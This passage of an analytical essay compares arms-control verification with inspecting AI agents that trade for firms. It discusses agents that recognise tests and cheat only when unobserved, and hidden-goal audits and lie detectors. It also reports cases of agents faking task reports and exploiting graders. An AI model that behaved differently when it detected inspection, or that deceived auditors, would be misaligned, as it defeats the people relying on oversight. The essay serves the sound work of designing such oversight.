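A standing body also depends on its members. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the OPCW's staff establish the facts and may not take instructions from any government. But an Executive Council of member states judges whether a country has complied, and the chemical attacks in Syria and in Salisbury, England, polarised the council. Members also control the money. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing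 a quarter of its €83 million budget, mainly because the United States hadn't paid. The OPCW warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, which had only just restarted. The bombs destroyed there by September were the first since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

### The inspection that nobody requests

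The OPCW routinely inspects sites that countries have declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. According to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. If it doesn't, the inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

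The right is strong on paper, but no country has ever used it. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba accused the United States, yet neither accuser asked for an inspection.

Tucker gives several reasons why countries hold back from requesting challenge inspections. The accuser suffers politically, may have to expose its intelligence sources, and risks a challenge inspection in return. The inspection may also achieve nothing, since inspectors are unlikely to find filled chemical shells, and a poorly run one could weaken the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that countries don't request an inspection when a great power backs the suspect.

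Countries also have gentler options. Trapp reports that informal clarifications and technical assistance resolved a range of problems before the war in Syria. As of November 2026, some members had asked for clarification of reports about a chemical stockpile in Sudan, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). By contrast, the United States led airstrikes a week after the April 2018 attack in Douma without requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that it should have requested one.

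The right may still deter some violations, but nobody can tell from a record with no inspections in it.

A would have similar reasons to hesitate. An accusation could end a profitable deal, and A might have to reveal which of its customers it invented. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. A's contract could likewise give the inspector automatic access to B's logs if, for example, an invented customer receives a marketing offer.

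### Who could inspect an agent

Each kind of arms inspector has a rough counterpart among AI agents.

| Inspector | Counterpart in arms control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A's own agent | The rival's inspectors | It may gain from finding a breach, and it sees B's secrets |
| The platform where the agents trade | A standing body | It earns money from deals and may go easy on big customers |
| An independent AI auditor | A borrowed outside body | It may favour whoever pays it |

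A platform can inspect only firms that have accepted its rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish these shared environments from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. If A and B meet on the open internet, they have to name an inspector in the contract.

Some of the bias comes from the payments. If A's agent judges whether B has broken the contract, and A receives B's deposit if the agent finds a violation, A gains from every false accusation. The contract could send the deposit to someone else, but A would then have to recover its losses another way.

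B could also bribe the auditor. If a breach is worth 5 to B and the auditor earns 1 for the inspection, both would gain from splitting the proceeds. An AI auditor might help B without a bribe. If it runs on the same model as B's agent, it may share that agent's blind spots or pick up signals that a person would miss. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends rotating the overseers and keeping the people who tune agents for performance away from the detection thresholds. The drawback of rotation is that a new auditor knows less about what is normal for B.

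### Planting violations

An auditor that never finds anything has little reason to keep looking. Rahman (2010) offers a solution in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. Bob could invent a mismatch if she paid him extra for reporting one, and he could skip the counting if she paid him the same whatever he reported. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

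Suppose A hires an auditor to read B's logs and plants a fake violation in 5% of them. Reading a log costs the auditor 1. Under Rahman's formula, A pays 1/0.95, or about 1.05, when the auditor passes a log without a fake, and 1/0.05, or 20, when it catches a fake. An auditor that reads every log earns 2 per log on average, or 1 after costs. An auditor that reads nothing also earns 1, whether it passes every log or flags every log. If A pays slightly more than these amounts, reading the logs becomes the best choice.

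If B might really cheat, A should also pay the auditor for any real violation it can document. Otherwise, an auditor that finds a real violation in a log without a fake would lose its pay by reporting it.

Rahman's contract also fails if B and the auditor share what they know. B knows which violations are its own, so it could tell the auditor to ignore those and report the rest, and the auditor would still collect its full pay. To prevent this, A has to keep B and the auditor from communicating. It also has to give the auditor a copy of the logs without B's signatures, because a missing signature would reveal a fake.

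Planted violations are common elsewhere. Rahman mentions that American airport security tests its baggage screeners by adding images of bombs to their screens.

A second model could check the auditor's work instead. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), the auditor is a monitor that must support each accusation with evidence from the record. A second, fixed model then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation or, if the monitor reported no problem, whether it missed one. The monitor's reward depends on that verdict, so a mistake by the second model can lead to the wrong reward.

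### Small auditors and large agents

Public inspectorates may struggle to hire people who understand the most advanced AI systems. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI auditors could make up for the shortage, but a cheap one will often be less capable than the agent it inspects.

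Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (*PROBE*, October 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to audit a flight-booking agent with 30 billion parameters. The auditor posed as a customer and tried to get the agent to break any of 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars. It saw only the agent's replies. Separate checks with access to the full record determined whether the agent had broken a rule. Over 50 conversations, the best of the trained auditors exposed violations of 12 rules, while an untrained auditor with 30 billion parameters exposed violations of 7.

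But an AI judge helped score four of the rules, and it agreed with human annotators only 40% of the time. One auditor learned to exploit its mistakes. During training, the judge's reports of the agent acting without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check confirmed none of them. When the researchers rescored the results using only fixed checks, the best of the trained auditors had exposed 11 rule violations, and the untrained auditor had still exposed 7.

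An untrained 30-billion-parameter model that only acted as a cooperative customer exposed 12, one more than the trained auditors. It did so because it completed bookings and so reached a rule that applies only after a booking is completed. A could learn a lot about B's agent by doing some ordinary business with it.

The small auditor succeeded partly because it only had to provoke mistakes, not judge the booking agent's behaviour. The agent also wasn't trying to hide its mistakes.

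### "After detection—what?"

Iklé (1960), writing at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In 1961 he put the problem as a question, "After detection—what?", and he later ran the US arms control agency.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé's answer centres on the distinction between restorative and punitive responses. A restorative response returns the injured state to the position it would have had without the agreement, for example by resuming the weapons programme it gave up. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than it would have been without the agreement. A state that expects only a restorative response may see little to lose by cheating, because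 it would gain if undetected and break even if caught.

To punish a violation, the injured side has to buy more weapons and risk an arms race. Iklé expected that it might choose to protect its other policies instead, and that world opinion would soon move on. Roberts adds that a violation of a treaty with many members often threatens only a few of them, so the rest have little reason to act. Allies may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s, the United States failed to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

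A's response to a breach is restorative if A only takes back the records B hasn't paid for and leaves. B then loses whatever future trade with A was worth to it, which may be nothing.

### Detecting a violation in time

The IAEA quantifies a standard similar to the American one of detecting a serious violation in time to respond. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material a state would need for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing.

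| Material | Time to make bomb components | Standard detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For detection to prevent a violator from profiting, the timing has to satisfy

detection delay + response time < time the violator needs to profit

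A state that diverts plutonium metal could have bomb components within ten days, while inspectors might take a month to notice. The condition fails before anyone has begun to respond. It is easier to meet if the state needs a whole arsenal to profit. Suppose building one takes two years, inspectors notice the missing material within three months, and other states need a year to respond. Detection and response then take 15 months, nine months less than the state needs to build the arsenal.

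Suppose B's agent can copy A's entire customer file in ten seconds. If A's agent reads the access log once a minute and takes one second to cut B off, B has an average of 31 seconds to copy the file and usually gets all of it. If A's agent reads the log every second, B has at most two seconds and gets at most a fifth of the file, but nobody could check in that time whether the alarm was false.

A can instead slow the copying. If the file has 100,000 records and A's server releases only 500 a day, B needs 200 days to get them all. Even if A takes a week to detect misuse and another day to respond, B will have copied only 4,000 records, or 4% of the file.

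### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, and after that each country had only its own national technical means to monitor compliance. In 2013 the United States raised concerns with Russia about a new cruise missile, and in 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

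Podvig and Woolf (2019) reconstruct the American case in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. The United States believed that Russia had tested the missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, which broke the treaty if it was the same missile. Russia said the long-range tests had involved a different missile.

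Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was, by all indications, convincing, but Washington never released it to Russia or the public. Washington didn't name the missile until late 2017 or describe the violation publicly until November 2018. The treaty's own commission first met formally about the dispute in late 2016. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing a solution. Russia refused and made its own accusations, including that American land-based missile-defence launchers could fire banned cruise missiles.

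The United States left the treaty in August 2019. This restored its right to build such missiles, but it also removed the ban that Russia was accused of breaking.

An earlier dispute ended better. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences didn't allow one. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it couldn't deny where the radar stood. In 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar. By then it wanted the START treaty, and American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START while the radar remained. Russia had no comparable incentive in the 9M729 dispute.

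The seriousness of a violation didn't determine the response either. The Krasnoyarsk radar had little military value. In 2007, by contrast, Russia tested a multiple-warhead version of a single-warhead missile. START arguably prohibited this, and the new version allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of extra warheads, but the United States chose not to object. The two countries agreed to treat the missile as a new type, and Russia attached a red box to its container so that inspectors could distinguish it from the single-warhead version.

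### Remedies between firms

A has remedies that states usually lack. If B has paid a deposit, B no longer holds the money, so A doesn't have to decide whether punishing B is worth the expense. But someone has to decide whether B has forfeited the deposit, and A should avoid Washington's mistake of making an accusation without releasing the evidence. The contract could specify what evidence counts and require A to show it to the inspector.

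Some actions are also reversible for a while. If A's payments to suppliers stay pending for three days, A has three days to detect a fraudulent one and cancel it. This rollback period lengthens the time a violator needs to profit. It briefly delays payment to honest suppliers, and it can't help with data that B has already copied.

A platform can exclude an agent that breaks its promises. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes three levels: confining the agent to low-value deals under closer scrutiny, removing it for a fixed time, and banning it permanently. OPCW members imposed a reversible exclusion in 2021, when they suspended Syria's voting rights. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the members restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". That change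 followed the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, so the restoration is weak evidence that the suspension worked. As with reputation records, the exclusion has to cover the firm as well as its agent.

Finally, A can hold B legally liable. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns that penalties may be unfair to firms whose agents do things nobody programmed. That is a serious objection to criminal penalties, but a firm that breaks a contract usually owes damages whether or not it meant to, so A doesn't have to prove what B's agent intended. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect advice its chatbot gave a customer about refunds. Legal claims are slow, however, and A can collect no more than the assets B has left when A wins.

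### What a false alarm can cost

Harsh remedies are dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. In the earlier example of monthly data sales, B complied because its expected future gain of 5.7 was more than the 4 it could make by misusing the records.

Suppose A audits B every month, wrongly flags an honest B 5.9% of the time (the tuned trigger's rate), and ends the deal after any alarm. The chance that the deal continues each month falls from 95% to 0.95 × 0.941, or about 89%, and B's expected future gain falls to about 2.5. B now does better by misusing the records, so ending the deal over false alarms has given an honest partner a reason to cheat. Even if B stays honest, the chance of getting through 12 audits without a false alarm is only 48%.

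A could instead suspend B's access while a person reviews the alarm. If B loses one month's gain to each false alarm and the reviewer always clears an innocent B, B's expected future gain is about 5.4, and B again has a reason to comply. A can still use software to cut B off within a second, as long as the cut-off is only a pause and the deposit stays in place until the review ends.

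## Agents that deceive their inspectors

Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and clear a party that is cheating. In the 1980s Iraq passed its regular nuclear inspections while secretly working towards a bomb. The Soviet Union hid an even larger biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that provided for no inspections. Both programmes were eventually discovered, but an AI agent would leave much less of the kind of evidence that exposed them.

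### How two states kept their secrets

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Shortly before it took effect, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which developed such weapons while posing as a civilian medical research organisation. At its peak it employed roughly 30,000 people.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In the early 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that lay downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

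By then the programme was no longer secret, because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied everything. Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992, and the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* records that Russia agreed that year to inspections to settle the remaining doubts. The visits stopped within a few years, and the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

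Iraq deceived its inspectors by doing its secret work elsewhere while letting the IAEA check the nuclear material it had declared, as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors gained the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Helped by a defector's information, they caught trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment that June, and in September they found documents on bomb design.

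The IAEA's members responded with the 1997 Model Additional Protocol. In countries that accept it, inspectors can visit every part of the nuclear fuel cycle and every building on a nuclear site, and take environmental samples elsewhere. Sampling works because enrichment plants shed tiny particles of uranium that are very hard to clean up. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had such a protocol in force.

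The table compares what exposed these programmes, or could have, with what B's agent would leave if it misused the customer file.

| Evidence against a state | Evidence against an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Physical traces, such as uranium particles or anthrax victims | Computer records, often on B's own machines |
| Thousands of staff, any of whom might talk | A few employees at most, since copies of the agent can do the work |
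| Defectors | An employee, or an agent that someone has trained to report breaches |
| Years of work and expensive concealment | Seconds of work and almost no expense |

Even the evidence in the left-hand column was slow to emerge. Biopreparat kept its secret for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected, so having many participants doesn't guarantee that one of them will talk.

If B hands over a copy of its agent, A can question it thousands of times from the same starting point, and the agent won't remember the earlier attempts. Arms control inspectors had no such advantage with the people they interviewed. But the answers are useful only if the agent behaves the same way under questioning as it does in actual use.

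### How test recognition weakens deterrence

In the inspection game, A had to inspect at least 20% of the time when B gained *G* = 1 from a missed violation and lost *L* = 4 from a detected one. That calculation assumed that B couldn't tell when an inspection was coming.

Suppose instead that B's agent sometimes notices signs of an inspection. It gets a warning in a share *a* of inspections and, mistakenly, in a share *f* of ordinary periods. It always complies after a warning and considers cheating only without one. If A inspects with probability *p*, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a period without a warning contains an inspection. Deterrence requires

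*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, and suppose A inspects in 20 periods out of 100. The agent gets a warning in 16 of those inspections and misses four. It also gets a false warning in eight of the 80 ordinary periods, which leaves 72 without one. Four of the 76 periods without a warning therefore contain an inspection, so the agent's risk of inspection in those periods is about 5%, well below the 20% that would deter it. To restore deterrence, A has to inspect in about 53% of periods.

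The next table keeps *f* at 0.1 and shows what happens as the agent gets better at recognising inspections. A can inspect more often, or keep inspecting 20% of the time and raise the penalty.

| Share of inspections the agent recognises (*a*) | Inspection rate needed if *L* = 4 | Loss *L* needed if A inspects 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 7.2 |
| 0.80 | 53% | 18 |
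| 0.90 | 69% | 36 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 360 |
| 1 | 100% | no loss is large enough |

When B can recognize inspections, A's records also understate how often B cheats. If A keeps inspecting 20% of the time when *a* = 0.8, B cheats in 76 periods out of 100. But A finds a violation in only four of its 20 inspections, so it would estimate that B cheats 20% of the time. When *a* = 0.99, A would find violations in 1% of its inspections, while B cheated in 72% of periods.

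The agent benefits only from the gap between *a* and *f*. If ordinary periods set off warnings as often as inspections do, the agent learns nothing from the warnings, and a 20% inspection rate is enough again. A can therefore narrow the gap by making inspections look more like ordinary business or by making ordinary business look more like an inspection.

### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. An agent with the invented values above, *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, would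 score 0.85.

Agents at work may notice fewer than four inspections out of five. Li and colleagues prompted the models to look for tests, and they regard the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Most of the tests were also standard benchmarks, which look very different from a check on a data licence. However, the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the 12 and may do better.

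Models often recognise a test without saying so. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after various interactions whether they had been in a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that models that mention tests less often may not be recognising them less often. Anthropic likewise described test awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized".

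Inspectors might examine a network's internal activity for signs that an agent recognizes a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found activity patterns in six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones. But these patterns hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness.

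Donnelly's team tested whether such readings could show that a model had recognised a particular conversation as a test. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took the conversation for a test, then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted it reliably. The symbol was also an imperfect guide to whether the model was being tested. When the prompt reminded the model of its identity, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of exam questions, but in only 5% of answers to a well-known safety test and 15% of answers in real conversations. The model had mostly learned to recognise exam questions, which should have made the symbol easier to predict.

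### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An agent's ability to recognise a test matters to A only if it changes how the agent acts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a change in a small experiment by a pseudonymous researcher. In a test that offered an obvious chance to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

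peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one test environment, and the model was told about the benchmark instead of having to notice it. Still, it suggests that a new version of a model can respond to inspections in a way that its predecessor didn't, so A should repeat its tests whenever B upgrades.

Anthropic's audits provide similar evidence. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators reading the model's internal activity linked a concrete choice to a belief that the situation was a test. The figure was 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Another reason for caution about the 43% is that it is hard to tell from internal activity whether a model has recognised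 a test without saying so.

An agent might behave well in a test because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In work on open models cited by Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing statements of test awareness changed the models' answers only slightly. The effect of test awareness probably varies a lot between models, so A can't assume that it is small for B's model.

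Developers and outside evaluators have already discounted some of their own tests. Anthropic withheld full results from three extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often said they were tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model for a similar reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

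### Searching for hidden aims

A could also hire an auditor to find out whether B's agent pursues an aim that B hasn't disclosed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 models built for the purpose. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and was trained not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

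Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity were less effective and helped mainly with the easier models. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the aim, at least one of five runs would find it 89% of the time. But using conversation alone, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, while it found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16. An auditor that asks the wrong kind of question will usually ask it again. With a better tool, it found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs, so A should vary the method before repeating the audit.

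The benchmark also can't show how often an auditor would accuse an honest model, because every model was hiding something and the auditor always made ten guesses. In a real dispute, A would have to narrow the ten guesses down to one accusation and prove it.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers had first screened 13 models and kept those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model. This screening made the experiment cleaner, but it would have excluded models whose hidden aims showed only rarely or subtly. Human teams have had mixed results too. Three of four teams found the hidden goal in the 2025 Anthropic exercise described earlier, but in another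 exercise that year, conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Lie detectors

A lie detector for a language model is usually a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is honest. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested several on two kinds of lie. In one test, they instructed models to lie about facts the models knew. In the other, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and then asked the models about it.

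Each score in the table averages the share of lies a detector caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. Random guessing would score 50%.

| What the detector reads | Lies the model was told to tell | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Internal activity when asked "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

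Detectors did better on more capable models when the models were told to lie, but B's agent would more likely lie because of its training or because a lie would help it close a deal. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with two Llama models. The detectors identified instructed lies almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies by the smaller model and 2% by the larger one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the detectors failed. This could matter here because an agent bargaining for a firm is also playing a role.

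A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 82% on the lies from training. But Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying, so the test favoured the judge. They point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because researchers can't label a false statement as a lie until they have shown that the model believes otherwise, which already requires some way of detecting the lie. Such tests therefore leave out models whose lies researchers have no way to detect.

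The detectors might help A decide where to look more closely. They can't justify keeping B's deposit.

### Inspections that look like ordinary dealings

If an agent behaves well only when it recognises an inspection, A can make inspections harder to recognise. The UK institute's tests simulate real use, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) says they must be realistic enough for a model's behaviour in them to indicate how it would act in similar real situations. According to the study, some tasks may look suspicious however well they are staged, because AI models probably don't do such high-stakes work yet. A data licence is easier to test realistically, since A can place test orders that resemble its real ones.

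Better still, A can inspect real dealings afterwards. In the spot checks described earlier, the random draw comes only after the agent has acted, so the agent can't have any warning. In the formula, *a* then equals *f*, and the required rate drops back to 20%.

This defeats an agent that behaves well only in tests, however good it is at recognising them. It doesn't help with a breach that is never logged. An agent that waits to defect until the stakes are high enough will also pass every check before then.

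### Checking outcomes instead of statements

An inspector can compare an agent's report with what happened instead of judging whether the agent is honest. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday office and shopping tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added pressures such as a broken tool or a conflicting order from someone in authority. An AI judge then compared each report with the record of the agent's actions. It didn't count honest mistakes or failures that the agent admitted as deception.

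The share of runs in which the judge found deception ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. In one run, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original file's name and told the user that it had sent the printable label. It got a higher score for completing the task than an agent that admitted the problem.

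The same study also tried a detector that replays the agents' transcripts through a different, openly available model and reads that model's internal activity, so A could use it without access to B's model. The detector caught 18.9% of runs with false reports when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral steps, and 56.8% when it allowed them on 2%. The runs averaged 16 steps. If false alarms were independent, about 15% of honest runs of that length would trigger at least one at the stricter threshold, and about 28% at the looser one. When A has the record, comparing the report with it is more useful.

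A persuasive account can lead a reader to dismiss good evidence. When automatic graders accused Fable 5.2 of cheating in some runs, peralice at first thought the graders had bugs, because the model's explanations seemed so honest. But the code contained different numbers from those the model had reported.

Outcome checks work against false reports whether the agent is lying, is confused or has talked itself into believing them. These checks fail when A can't observe the outcome, as with a hidden copy.

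### Several independent sources

In 2003 the United States presented satellite images of trucks at an Iraqi site as evidence of chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that they were probably water trucks, which inspectors had earlier seen up close. Combining sources can therefore protect an honest party as well as expose a cheat. UNIDIR argues that it also strengthens deterrence, because a violator can't be sure what the combined evidence will reveal.

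Three checks that each miss half of all breaches will together miss only 12.5% of them if they fail independently, but 50% if they all fail in the same situations. B could alter its own log, its agent's reports and its agent's reasoning, so these are not three independent sources. A's own query records, a bank statement and a marketing offer to an invented customer are much more independent.

This protects A against a forged log or a rehearsed story, because B would have to falsify evidence held by people it doesn't control. It does little against misuse that none of the sources covers, such as training a credit model on a copy of the file.

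### Rewards for reporting a breach

Defectors revealed things that inspectors had missed, so A could offer a reward to anyone who reports a breach by B. A should pay only for evidence that others can check, since the reward also gives people a reason to invent breaches. If an employee of B expects to lose 3 by coming forward and thinks there is a 60% chance that the evidence will hold up, the reward has to be more than 5, because 60% of 5 is 3.

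Money doesn't motivate an agent in the same way. An agent instructed to maximise B's profit gains nothing from a payment to anyone else, so somebody would have to train it to report. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained GPT-4.1 to admit hidden objectives when questioned, offers some evidence that this could work. Its score reaches 1 only if a model admits every hidden objective and never confesses to one it doesn't have. On one direct question, training raised the score from 0 to 0.98. The trained model also scored 0.90 when it answered for transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1, so a model might be able to report on the conduct of an untrained copy. On two questions about harm, it scored only 0.32 and 0.55.

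These models answered questions, which is easier than deciding to contact the other side about a breach. B also has little reason to train its agent to inform on B. A could make the training a condition of the deal and use remote attestation to check that B runs the trained version, but B could still do the forbidden work with a different agent.

Extra witnesses make a breach more likely to be reported, but they help less when they are agents than when they are people. If 1,000 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, at least one almost certainly will. If 1,000 copies of an agent know and they all make the same choice, the chance of a report is still 1%. Real copies would vary somewhat, but their choices would be far from independent.

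A report can reveal a breach that left no trace in any record A can see, such as copying the file to a machine A doesn't know about. But a person or agent must know about the breach and be willing to report it. If B's agent copies the file by itself and tells nobody, A has no one to reward for reporting it.
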